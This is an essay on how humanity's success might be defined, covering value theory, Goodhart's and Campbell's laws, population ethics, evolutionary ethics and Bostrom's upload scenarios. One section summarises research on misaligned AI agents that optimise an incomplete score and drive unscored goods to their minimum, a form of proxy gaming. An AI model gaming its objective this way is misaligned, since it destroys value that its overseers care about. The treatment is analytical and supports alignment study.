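# Defining a single criterion of success for humanity

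## What a criterion of success for humanity has to do

People often call humanity a success, and some call it a failure. A criterion of success for humanity is a rule for settling such claims by determining which of two states of humanity, or two whole histories of it, is better and what makes it better. Writers have proposed several single measures, including the number of descendants people leave, measured intelligence, capacity for work, and happiness. The subject belongs mainly to ethics and value theory (the study of what is good), but much of its vocabulary and some of the confusion about it come from evolutionary biology.

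### Success as description and success as judgement

In one sense, "success" is shorthand for something an observer can count, such as how many members a species has, how widely it has spread, how long it has lasted, or how much of the surrounding living matter it consumes. Calling a species successful in this sense does not praise it. Desmond and Ramsey (2023) point out in the introduction to the essay collection *Human Success* that this sense allows many measures, and that different species lead on different ones. Hardly any other large animal comes close to humans in number, except perhaps the livestock that humans breed. Tardigrades, eight-legged creatures about ten thousand times smaller than a person, also do very well on numbers and range, and they barely compete with people.

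In its other use, "success" expresses a value judgement, but the standard varies. For Aristotle and his followers, a life succeeds when it fulfils the purpose of a human life. But a man "driven by a desire for success" usually wants money or rank, perhaps to his family's detriment. Desmond and Ramsey think this ambiguity may be part of the word's appeal. A writer who reports that humans live in deserts, tundra and rainforest, and then calls them "successful", adds approval to a fact about where humans live without justifying that approval.

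The descriptive measures rank even closely related species differently. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that also spread over a vast territory, lasted about two million years before going extinct. *Last appearance of Homo erectus at Ngandong, Java, 117,000–108,000 years ago* (Rizal, Westaway and Zaim, 2019) dates its last known remains. *Homo sapiens* has lasted roughly 300,000 years, less than a sixth as long, though at far higher population densities. *Homo erectus* therefore ranks well ahead on persistence to date, while *Homo sapiens* ranks far ahead on numbers or on still being alive.

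The choice of comparison matters too. Andrew Buskell, in *Human Success*, a review of the collection, singles out the anthropologist Susan Antón's argument that people flatter themselves by comparing humans with other primates. Human ancestors left the usual primate way of life nearly two million years ago, so the fair comparison is with *Homo erectus*, and next to that species the human record looks less remarkable. Neither comparison shows whether it is better for a species to last long or to be numerous, and more fossils would not settle that question.

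### Why facts alone do not settle it

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no value judgement follows logically from facts alone. For example, there are about eight times as many people now as in the eighteenth century, but it follows that humanity is doing better only if we also assume that having more people is better.

In *Evolutionary Success*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) looks for the missing premise in a list of six possible bases of value, which he takes from the political philosopher Robert McShea. Three lie outside human beings: God, reason and nature. The other three are the unique individual, culture and human nature. Daniel McShea claims that the list is complete, and he quickly rejects most of it. Nobody has reliable access to God's preferences. Reason, in the narrow sense of strict logical entailment, can derive values from other values but cannot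 supply the first ones. Nature has no values, and even if it turned out to favour complexity, people could still prefer simplicity. If individual preference is the basis, success is whatever each person thinks it is, and anyone can change their mind at any time. Culture has a similar defect on a larger scale, since a society that prizes technology can tell one that prizes simplicity only that they differ.

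That leaves human nature, which McShea takes to mean the wants and cares that people broadly share despite their different customs. On this basis, success is what humans generally approve of. He also keeps a second basis, what the evolutionary process "values", though this is admittedly a metaphor for what it tends to promote.

McShea's dismissal of reason will not persuade everyone. He grants that he uses the word in Hume's sense. A follower of Kant uses it more broadly, and thinks that practical reasoning can itself establish what people ought to do. Buskell objects instead to the appeal to human nature. Investigators can only question people who already have a culture, so it is hard to find out what all humans share beneath their cultures. And if a genocidal society wiped out all the others, its members would be the only people left to approve. McShea could answer that the standard is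 the deep sentiments of the species, not the survivors' approval. That answer works only if those sentiments condemn the massacre, and he says it is very difficult to state exactly what they contain.

A criterion of success has to stay the same across the whole comparison. His warning against switching standards is the part of his chapter that holds up best in these disputes. Suppose a writer takes population growth as the standard and shows that humans have succeeded for most of their history. If people later start to limit their numbers and the writer counts this as further success, the standard has changed from what evolution promotes to what people want (plenty and happiness), and the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

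McShea goes further, claiming that success on one basis is irrelevant to success on another. This seems too strong, since populations often grow because fewer children die, and in those cases growth is some evidence that lives are going better. But he is right that the link has to be investigated and can't be inferred from the definition of success.

Using only one basis may still not produce a single standard. McShea lists around twenty variables that biologists have said increase over the history of life, including body size, intelligence, energy use, diversity and several kinds of complexity. These can conflict. For example, a species' complexity might make it prone to extinction. Evolution provides no weights for trading one variable against another, so there is no overall score. The human-nature basis has a similar problem. People probably value both the efficient use of resources and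 the free development of human potential, and McShea doubts that they know themselves well enough to say what mixture is best. He shows that biology does not provide the weights, but he does not try to settle whether ethical argument can.

### The case for several concepts of success

According to Desmond and Ramsey's summary of her chapter in the collection, the philosopher Marion Hourdequin opposes reducing success to a scientific concept and wants to keep several concepts, because people have several goals. Buskell reports her as holding that even an uncontroversial component of success, such as the persistence of the lineage, leaves room for different, equally valid criteria. A few thousand survivors on one island would keep the species going, and so would ten billion people spread over every continent. Whether both cases count equally depends on why someone wants the species to persist.

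This is a convincing account of how people use the word, but it gives less help to someone who must choose between two futures, one better by the first concept and the other by the second. Even if several concepts are legitimate, that person still has to choose among them or find a rule for combining them. Desmond and Ramsey note the related problem that speaking of success allows for failure, so some ways of living will have to count as failures, and a pluralist owes the people who live that way a reason.

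### Whose success, and over what period

"Humanity" can mean the biological species, the people now alive, everyone who will ever live, or a shared undertaking that passes from one generation to the next. Suppose everyone now alive enjoyed a long and pleasant life but nobody had children. That might be a fair success for the people now alive, but the species would die out.

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) compares three explanations of why such an ending would be bad, each of which relies on a different view of what humanity is. The first is that extinction forfeits an enormous amount of welfare that future people could have had. This explanation depends on the claim that adding happy lives makes the world better, which some philosophers deny. The second, which Knutzen takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is that extinction destroys what people now value and want to see preserved.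 The third starts from Jonathan Bennett's 1978 remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while some of its long endeavours were incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science.

The second and third explanations differ over a world in which contented generations repeat the same way of life forever. Nothing that people value is lost there, so the preserver has little to object to, but humanity's unfinished work never gets done. Knutzen offers the project view tentatively, possibly as a supplement to the concern for future welfare, and concedes that it is difficult to say what humanity's goals should be. Knutzen also argues that the need to feed the hungry, however urgent, gives humanity no reason to carry on existing, while the chance of discovering intelligent life on other worlds might. Even if that is correct, it only addresses why humanity should continue. A criterion of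 success also has to reflect how well things are going while humanity exists, and hunger surely matters to that.

The same facts can count as success or failure depending on the period considered. Desmond (2023), in *Future Human Success*, cites an estimate that humans took 13% of the yearly growth of plant matter in 1910 and 25% in 2005. Judged by ecological dominance over that century alone, humanity did very well. But Desmond argues that beyond some point more dominance now means less later, because the ecosystems that sustain it give way. The same rise could then be a success over a hundred years and a failure over a thousand. Nobody knows where that point lies, and he warns against undue pessimism, since economic output grew seventeenfold over the same years. *Ultimate Success*, a post on the blog Do the Math, takes a longer view and asks, without claiming to know, whether a ten-thousand-year-old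 civilisation is in its infancy or nearer its end. The record of *Homo erectus* is complete, but anyone judging *Homo sapiens* must either assess only the past or forecast the rest.

### What quantity to use

A criterion is different from an indicator, which is a measurable quantity that usually moves with what matters but isn't itself what matters. Population growth might be an indicator of plenty, for the reason already given, but it is a poor criterion if, as Desmond observes, the population could keep growing rapidly while misery increased. Indicators are necessary because what matters is often hard to observe, but it is a mistake to keep trusting an indicator that no longer moves with what matters.

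This relies on an older distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about. Money is the usual example of something with instrumental value. Some goods have both kinds of value. People study partly because understanding is worth having and partly because a degree can lead to a profession. Desmond compares social status to a gatekeeper, since people with more of it tend to be healthier and happier. If everyone strove for status and nobody became healthier or happier, the striving would be worth little. A final criterion therefore has to rest on something with intrinsic value, though it need not include everything that has it. Many environmental ethicists regard biodiversity and animal welfare as good in themselves, but a criterion of success for humanity can leave them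 out as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of how good the whole world is.

Many proposals ultimately rest on welfare, or wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of welfare. According to hedonism, it consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. According to desire theory, it consists in getting what one wants. According to objective list theory, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Some philosophers hope to explain the list by a single idea, the development and exercise of central human capacities. Von Kriegstein argues in *Perfection and Success* that this idea yields a plausible list only if one uses the list to shape the idea.

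For any proposed quantity, we can ask whether anyone can define and measure it for humanity as a whole, whether two worlds with the same score can differ in what matters, what happens when the score is as high as possible, and whom it gives little or no weight.

### How to combine it across people

If a criterion uses a quantity that each person has separately, such as welfare, it still needs a rule for combining the amounts across people. Suppose humanity could have one of two histories. In the first, ten billion people are alive at any time for 1,000 years, and then humanity dies out. In the second, one billion are alive at any time for 100,000 years. Suppose also that welfare can be measured on a scale where zero is a year of life that is neither good nor bad, and that each person's year scores 8 in the first history and 6 in the second.

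| Measure | First history | Second history | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at one time | 10 billion | 1 billion | First |
| Duration | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | Second |
| Average welfare per year of life | 8 | 6 | First |
| Total welfare, first 1,000 years | 80 trillion | 6 trillion | First |
| Total welfare, whole history | 80 trillion | 600 trillion | Second |

Every row compares the same two histories, but which one comes out better depends on the quantity, the period and the rule of combination. Totals and averages also ignore how welfare is distributed. If half the people in the first history lived at a welfare level of 12 and the other half at 4, all of its figures would stay the same, though many people would think that history worse than one in which everybody lived at 8.

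## How to test a proposed criterion

Suppose someone proposes that humanity succeeds to the extent that it has more of some quantity. Each of the four questions listed earlier can expose a different kind of fault in the proposal:

1. *Is the quantity defined and measurable for humanity as a whole?* Some quantities make sense for one person but have no total. A relative measure such as an IQ score places people against each other, so if everyone improves equally, nobody's place changes. A proposal fails here if two people can accept it, agree on all the facts, and still be unable to work out which of two worlds scores higher.
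2. *Can two worlds with the same score differ in what matters?* This question detects omissions. The way to look for them is to hold the score fixed and vary everything else, such as health, freedom or how evenly people share what they have. If one of the two worlds is plainly better, the score leaves something out.
3. *What happens when the score is pushed as high as it will go?* Two good things often rise together at ordinary levels, so a measure of one can seem to cover both. At high levels they may compete for the same time and resources. A proposal fails if the score keeps rising while the world gets worse.
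4. *Whom does it count for little or nothing?* Some people's fortunes barely affect a score. Capacity for work, for example, gives little weight to anyone too ill to work. A proposal fails if a great harm to such a group leaves the score almost unchanged and its defender has no good reason for ignoring them.

A proposal that fails the first question isn't yet definite enough to be true or false. Failures on the other questions depend on judgements about what matters, which a defender may reject. A hedonist, for instance, will deny that two equally pleasant worlds can differ in value. That reply is legitimate, but the hedonist then has to defend it for every pair of equally pleasant worlds that other people consider unequal in value.

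### A worked case: life expectancy

Few people think long life is all there is to success, so life expectancy is a fairly neutral example. The usual figure is the average age that newborns would reach if, at every age, they died at the rates observed this year.

Life expectancy does well on the first question. Statisticians can calculate it for the whole world by pooling deaths and populations, although they have to estimate where countries do not register every death. But the defender has to choose between two versions. The usual figure falls sharply in an epidemic year, even if death rates recover the next year and that year's newborns live as long as expected. The other version is how long those newborns actually live, which is probably closer to what people care about, but nobody will know it for about a century.

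Life expectancy fails the second question. It is 75 in a world where everybody dies at 75, and also in a world where a quarter of all children die at birth and everyone else lives to 100. It would still be 75 if everybody spent all 75 years of their lives in prison.

Life expectancy fails the third question more gradually. Where it is low, people raise it with clean water, vaccines and safer childbirth, which also improve life in many other ways. Once those gains are used up, the remaining methods include banning mountaineering, confining people to safe buildings and keeping unconscious bodies alive on machines. The average can also rise without anyone living longer. If nine out of ten expected children would live to 80 and the tenth to 20, life expectancy is 74, but it rises to 80 if the tenth is never born. The higher average doesn't show that this outcome is better, which is a hard question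 in population ethics.

On the fourth question, a cure for blindness would count only so far as it prevented deaths. The figure describes only this year's death rates, so it leaves out everyone who will live in later centuries. It gives less weight to preventing a death at 85 than to preventing one at birth, but a defender can reasonably answer that the newborn has more to lose.

The defender could switch to healthy life expectancy, which gives less weight to years in poor health. This accounts for blindness, but someone has to decide how much a year without sight is worth, and death records don't contain that number. The prison would still score well. Life expectancy is therefore a good indicator, particularly where it is low, but a poor criterion.

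### Why a good indicator can be a bad target

An indicator that moves with many good things may stop doing so once it becomes a target. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation chose as an intermediate target whichever measure of the money supply had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, examines the British case, which followed a change of policy in 1971. Competition between British banks sometimes made it profitable to borrow money and put it straight back on deposit, which increased the money supply but had little effect on the wider economy.

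At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a blog, he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He says the law holds because the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and because the authorities, who also want to report success, may overlook the manipulation.

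The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin's 1996 work on accountability. Taken literally, it is too strong, since some measures remain good measures in official use.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from attempts to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposes that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples shows both kinds of damage. Some police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise this share by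 not recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the indicator. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed, which distorted the justice system.

Campbell gives many such cases. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the test. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was total weight and the smallest when it was the number of nails. When employment offices rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, which is a failure on the fourth question. Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. He names the census and the cost-of-living index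 as indicators that seem relatively immune.

### Divergence at the extremes

An indicator can also mislead even when nobody cheats or changes their behaviour. Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* starts with the observation that the tallest people aren't the best basketball players, although height helps. He explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent traits that each follow a bell curve.

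Suppose ten people are at least four standard deviations above average in intelligence. Since intelligence and conscientiousness are independent, these ten will probably be close to average in conscientiousness. Several hundred people will be at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about ten of them will also be at least two above average in conscientiousness. Someone who is three above average in intelligence and two above in conscientiousness is richer than someone who is four above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness, so the richest person is probably not the most intelligent.

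The gap depends on how strongly the two traits are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one trait will on average be only two above on the other. (Lewis gives this result for an R-square of 0.5, but a correlation of 0.5 means an R-square of 0.25.) This is only a tendency, and *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* discusses exceptions such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, who reached the top in bodybuilding, film and politics.

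In Lewis's model, the person with the highest score is probably not the best, but a higher score is still a reason to expect a better result. Lewis would still bet on the taller of two basketball players. A higher score makes things worse only if there is some additional factor, such as a trade-off. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) extends the idea to concepts. "Happiness" covers several things that usually go together, including pleasant emotions and a sense of meaning, so people who agree about ordinary lives can disagree about extreme ones.

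### Scoring only part of what matters

Suppose we divide a budget of 10 between two goods, x and y. The true value of the result is x times y, so each good is worth little without the other, but the criterion scores only x.

| x | y | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Between x = 2 and x = 5, the score and the true value rise together, so anyone who had seen only that range would conclude that x was an excellent measure. Beyond 5, every increase in the score lowers the true value, even though x is measured accurately throughout. At 9 the world is worse than it was at 2, and at 10 it has no value.

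A larger budget would not solve the problem. With 20 to spend, the best division gives a value of 100, but someone who maximises x still gets a value of zero. This happens because some of both goods is needed. If the true value were 2x + y, putting everything into x would be the right choice.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result. They write about artificial agents, but the mathematics applies to any process that keeps raising a score. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. An agent receives a score based on only some of the attributes and raises that score as far as the limits allow.

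Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unscored attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the score. This is why y ends at 0 in the example. They point out that the outcome need not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

By the second theorem, optimising any score that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes true value below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an unscored attribute can fall low enough. If the first condition does not hold, at least one incomplete score can be maximised without causing this unlimited loss of true value. One common reason for the first condition to hold is that each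 extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the last.

One of the two main remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold the unscored attributes fixed, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the two-goods example, someone with x = 2, y = 5 and 3 left unspent could then raise x to 5, which would raise value from 10 to 25. But someone who started at x = 2 and y = 8 could not improve, because nothing would be left in the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

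The other remedy is to keep revising the score. At x = 2 and y = 8, a little more x is worth four times as much as a little more y, so it makes sense to score x for a while. At x = 5, a little more of either is worth the same, so it makes sense to stop. This remedy works only if the agent gives up unscored goods solely to gain scored ones. If the agent might destroy unscored goods for almost no gain, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Under further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

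Both remedies help someone choose a target, but neither fixes a definition of success. To know when to stop scoring x, a person must already know how much x and y matter, so they must already have a better criterion than the score.

### Later refinements

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates the cases in which optimising a flawed measure does harm from those in which it does not. It treats the gap between the measure and the goal as an error and studies the effect of selecting for ever higher scores. In the weak case, the measure and the goal stop being correlated. In the strong case, selection drives the goal towards its worst value. In the benign case, the correlation also fades, but the goal still reaches its highest value.

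According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result of choosing the highest score depends heavily on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. For example, we might rank countries by figures that their governments report. If the real differences are small but a few officials misplace a decimal point, the top of the ranking will consist of mistakes. If the errors are small and a few countries really are exceptional, those countries will be at the top. And if the worst governments exaggerate most, the country with the highest score may be the worst. So a critic who points out that a measure is imperfect also has to show what happens to it at high scores.

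Another refinement is to check whether the criterion treats something that is only useful as a means as good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which an agent can stay in a state that is only useful as a means, or try for the final goal. Trying for the goal commits it to long periods in an ordinary state that yields little reward. If the means state earns even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent scores higher by staying there forever. The result depends on the goal taking so long to reach, but it shows that counting something like money as slightly good in itself can have more than a slight effect.

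### Is it fair to test the extremes?

A defender of life expectancy may feel that the third question is a debating trick, because nobody is likely to fill the world with unconscious bodies on life support. Whether they are right depends on what they are claiming.

The question is fair if the claim is that success consists of long life. A definition of success has to rank possible worlds correctly whether or not anyone will bring them about. If success consisted of x, then x = 9 and y = 1 would be better than 5 of each. Sensible people would stop at 5 because y matters too, but then they are using a different criterion. The damage begins halfway to the limit in the example, and ordinary administrative pressure was enough to cause it in the employment offices that Campbell describes.

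People's judgements about very strange worlds may be unreliable, and theories of welfare disagree most about technologically advanced futures. If a criterion fails in a world similar to ours, that should therefore count against it more than a failure in a world nobody can properly imagine.

The third question is much less fair if the claim is only that governments should try to raise life expectancy over the next twenty years. Raising x is good advice for someone at x = 2, even though it would be terrible advice at x = 9. It makes more sense to ask how far people will push the target, who would gain by distorting it, and whether anyone will notice when it stops working. Campbell recommends outside evaluators and suggests using several imperfect indicators together, though he notes that another researcher, Ridgeway, doubted this would help.

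A target can be worth having even if it would give absurd answers at the extremes, as long as people can check and revise it. A definition of success has to give the right answer at the extremes, but it can be open to manipulation by officials, provided nobody uses it to hand out money or promotions. Evidence that a measure has worked well as a target is therefore weak evidence that it defines success, because it may have been used only in the range where the score and the true value rise together.

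## Descendants and population size

Population is easy to define and count, so it is easier to measure than most proposed criteria. About 8.2 billion people are alive now. But writers who take their idea of success from evolutionary biology usually speak of fitness, a word biologists use in several ways, not all of which give a useful total for humanity.

### Three meanings of fitness

*Absolute fitness* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, usually counting only those that survive to breed. *Relative fitness* is absolute fitness divided by the population's average. If three women have one, two and three children, the average is two, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If each woman had twice as many children, their relative fitnesses would stay the same. The average relative fitness is 1 in every population that has any offspring, because dividing each number in a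 list by the list's average gives a list with an average of 1.

Natural selection depends on relative fitness. A gene variant spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than average, even if everybody leaves fewer than their parents did. Selection can go on for a million years without raising a species' mean relative fitness, and its population may shrink throughout. Relative fitness therefore fails as a criterion for the same reason an IQ score does, which is that both are measured against the population's own average.

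*Inclusive fitness*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, also counts the additional offspring that an individual helps relatives to have, weighted by how closely the individual and the relative are related. It leaves out any offspring the individual has only because of others' help. A woman who enables her sister to raise two more children gains as much inclusive fitness as she would from one more child of her own. This explains how selection can favour a worker bee that never breeds, but counting children towards a different person's fitness does not change the total number of children.

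A defender could instead measure humanity's success by its share of all mammals, but that share would also rise if every other mammal died out and no human gained anything.

### The limit on growth

This leaves absolute numbers, and they cannot keep rising. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and each person weighs 50 kg.

- Mass of humanity now: 8.2 billion × 50 kg = 4.1 × 10¹¹ kg
- Mass of the Earth: about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, which is 1.46 × 10¹³ times as much
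- Years until the two are equal: ln(1.46 × 10¹³) ÷ ln(1.01) = 30.3 ÷ 0.00995, or about 3,050

At 1% a year, a population doubles roughly every 70 years, and 44 doublings are enough. Settling other planets would only postpone the end of growth. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even if people spread in all directions at the speed of light, the resources they reached would grow much more slowly than an exponentially growing population. Between the 10,000th and 20,000th years of such an expansion, the volume of space within reach would grow eightfold, while a population growing at 1% a year would double more than 140 times.

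The growth rate is therefore a poor criterion for any long period. If humanity lasts another 100,000 years and its total mass stays below the Earth's, its average growth can be at most 0.03% a year, however well or badly people live. It makes more sense for the defender to count everyone who ever lives, which rewards a stable population that lasts, and this is the version most worth testing.

### Reasons for counting people

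Political writers treated a growing population as evidence of success long before anyone spoke of fitness. In *The Marks of a Good Government*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that the best form of government depends on each nation's circumstances, but that whether a particular people is well governed is a question of fact. Observers disagree about how to judge this. Some value public order and others individual liberty, and some want the state to be feared by its neighbours while others would rather it went unnoticed. Even if they agreed on the criteria, they could not measure moral qualities exactly. He therefore proposes counting the population. People form political associations to survive and prosper, and he takes their numbers to be the surest sign that they are doing so. He concludes that, other things being equal, the best government is the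 one under which the citizens multiply most, without help from immigration or colonies.

Rousseau treats population growth as an indicator, in this report's sense, of whether people survive and prosper. He excludes immigration because a country could fill up with newcomers while its own citizens died young. Inferring prosperity from growth was reasonable when hunger and disease kept populations down, but the inference is much weaker where people can choose how many children to have. Niger's population grows by about 3% a year and Japan's is shrinking, but people in Japan live more than twenty years longer. Rousseau could reply that his rule applies only when other things are equal, but they rarely are between countries, so the rule could rarely be used to compare them.

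In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), the English clergyman and philosopher William Paley argues that a country's total happiness changes over time nearly in proportion to its number of inhabitants. He defines happiness as an excess of pleasure over pain, holds that pleasures differ only in duration and intensity, and judges actions by whether they tend to increase the general happiness. He concludes that a falling population is the worst thing that can happen to a state, and that governments should put population growth ahead of every other political aim.

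Paley's argument depends on his belief that luxury adds little to happiness. He thinks ten people with enough to live on in good health enjoy more happiness together than five people with every advantage of wealth and power. If each of the five has 10 units of happiness, for a total of 50, he is right if each of the ten has 6, for a total of 60, but wrong if each has only 4, for a total of 40. Either way, the comparison is of total happiness, which depends on how happy each person is as well as on the number of people.

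The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make the best-known recent case against population decline in *After the Spike* (2025). Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most of the world, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion. It could then fall quickly. If every two adults have 1.6 children between them, each generation is four-fifths the size of the last, and after ten generations the population is about a tenth of what it was.

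Spears and Geruso argue that depopulation would be a loss. More people make more discoveries, and everybody can use a discovery without using it up. A large population can also support specialised goods, such as a treatment for a rare disease, that have high fixed costs and need many users. They answer the environmental objection by arguing that depopulation would come too late to do much about climate change. They also think that, other things being equal, it is better if more good lives are lived. They reject coercion and want the population to stabilise, not grow forever.

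In the argument from discoveries, people matter as a means, and the argument would weaken if a smaller but better educated population discovered just as much. People matter more fundamentally in the argument from good lives, but it would not support adding people whose lives were miserable. So none of these writers appears to value the number of people apart from the lives those people lead. The view that every human life has the same great worth, however it goes for the person living it, is hard to apply to people who do not exist yet, because it implies that creating a life of unrelieved agony makes the world better. Whether creating a *good* life makes the world better is a separate dispute, and answering yes leads to some of the hardest problems in adding up welfare.

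### Malthus against the older view

Thomas Robert Malthus attacked the link between population and welfare in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, as he believed it had in the United States. He supposed that food production can at best grow by a fixed amount every 25 years. If both start at 1, after 225 years the population would be 512 and the food supply 10. So either deaths must rise through hunger and disease, or births must fall because people delay marriage or turn to what Malthus called vice.

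Malthus thinks a large population shows that a country produces a lot of food, but not that its people eat well, since they may have multiplied until each had just enough to survive. He thinks such a population is also fragile, because people who already live on the least possible food have nothing to cut back on when the harvest fails.

Malthus doesn't dismiss population figures entirely. He argues that a country's happiness depends on how fast its population is growing, regardless of whether it is rich or poor, full or empty, because fast growth shows that food is plentiful for the moment. So he keeps Rousseau's idea that population is a sign of how well a country is doing, but prefers the rate of increase to the total. Paley largely conceded to Malthus, and his *Natural Theology* (1802) accepts that people in every country will multiply until they reach some degree of distress. Malthus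 became less gloomy, and the second edition of his essay in 1803 allows that people might avoid misery by marrying later and remaining chaste until then.

Bostrom thinks the two centuries after Malthus wrote refute only part of his case. Malthus's forecast was wrong for this period, as billions more people came to live much better than their ancestors. Average income rises when the economy grows faster than the population, which has happened partly because humans reproduce slowly and partly because people want fewer children than they could support. If either changed, population growth could overtake economic growth and push incomes back towards subsistence. Malthus was right that a population of the same size can live in plenty or at the edge of hunger.

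### Deriving ethics from evolution

Some nineteenth-century writers tried to make reproductive success more than a sign. Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argues in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that conduct is better the more evolved it is, meaning better adapted to preserving the individual, raising offspring and, at the highest stage, letting other people do the same. He measures life by its length multiplied by its breadth, which is roughly how much activity it contains, rather than simply counting survivors. An oyster that outlives a cuttlefish may therefore still have had less life. He also concedes that preserving life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain, which makes happiness the goal and evolution a guide to reaching it.

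The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's leading public defender, rejected the whole approach in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also argued that an evolutionary origin does not justify a motive, since the impulses of the thief and the murderer evolved just as sympathy did. In his view, social progress means replacing the struggle for existence with something better at every step.

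Huxley's examples count against the view that selection guarantees improvement. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a plague kills all mammals. The microbes have proved fitter, but the outcome isn't good. A follower of Spencer could reply that these examples rely on human sympathies, which are also products of evolution. That is true, and Huxley doesn't deny it. He argues that people have to choose among their evolved motives, and that knowing where the motives came from doesn't tell them which to follow. His grandson Julian Huxley reached the same conclusion in a 1936 paper that McShea cites, arguing that any purpose in evolution is only apparent, so if people want a purpose for the future they have to formulate it themselves.

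G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) argues more generally that it is a mistake, which Moore calls the naturalistic fallacy, to define "good" as some other property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. If "good" meant "leaving more descendants", no one who understood the words and knew that a way of life left more descendants could seriously wonder whether it was good. But many people do wonder about this, so the two expressions do not mean the same thing.

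This shows that nobody can win the argument for counting descendants by defining words, but it shows less about what is good than people often suppose. Before modern chemistry, people who understood the word "water" could wonder whether it was H₂O, and it was H₂O all along. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, even though the words differ in meaning. The argument also leaves open whether leaving descendants is good, and even whether it is the only good thing. Moore himself thought that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were the greatest goods, and he did not regard this as a definition. His argument counts just as much against defining "good" as "pleasant", so it gives no reason to prefer happiness to descendants. A defender of counting descendants can accept all of it and still say that more descendants make a better world, which is a substantive claim that we need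 cases to assess.

### Farmed chickens

The chicken is probably the most numerous bird that has ever lived. More than 25 billion are alive at any time, about three for every person. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lives in scattered populations in the forests of southern Asia. The junglefowl that people domesticated thousands of years ago were extremely successful if success is measured by number of descendants.

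Most chickens raised for meat live in crowded sheds. Breeders have selected them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and farmers usually slaughter them at around six weeks, although a chicken can live for several years. Hens kept for eggs live longer, often in cages. Most scientists who study the matter now think these birds have experiences. If they do, their large numbers do not make up for these conditions.

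A defender may answer that the chicken's success is fragile, because it would collapse if people stopped eating chicken. But this only adds duration to the score. If the farms ran for a million years, the score would be enormous and the birds would be no better off. A better answer is that the criterion is meant only for humanity. But two human worlds could each have ten billion people and last equally long. In one, people live roughly as they do now in a prosperous country. In the other, a small ruling group keeps everybody else as farmers keep chickens, and breeds them on schedule. A criterion that counts only the number of people ranks the two worlds as equal, and most people would reject it for that reason alone.

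### Bostrom's two scenarios

The third question is what happens when the score reaches its maximum. In Bostrom's two scenarios, competition to multiply continues without limit among beings far more capable than people are now. He presents them as an objection to the belief that evolution will keep improving things because it has done so until now. Both scenarios involve uploads, which are minds copied from brains onto computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so any type with a small economic advantage could multiply in days.

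The first scenario goes as follows:

1. Researchers learn to isolate particular mental abilities as modules and connect them to the modules of other minds.
2. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standard modules spread.
3. Uploads start to hire modules for tasks they used to do themselves. They begin with arithmetic, move on to language, and finally hire modules to make their personal decisions.
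4. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves resemble people who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient and gradually lose ground.
5. Eventually the economy consists of intricate and intelligent systems, none of which may be conscious. There is great wealth but nobody to enjoy it.

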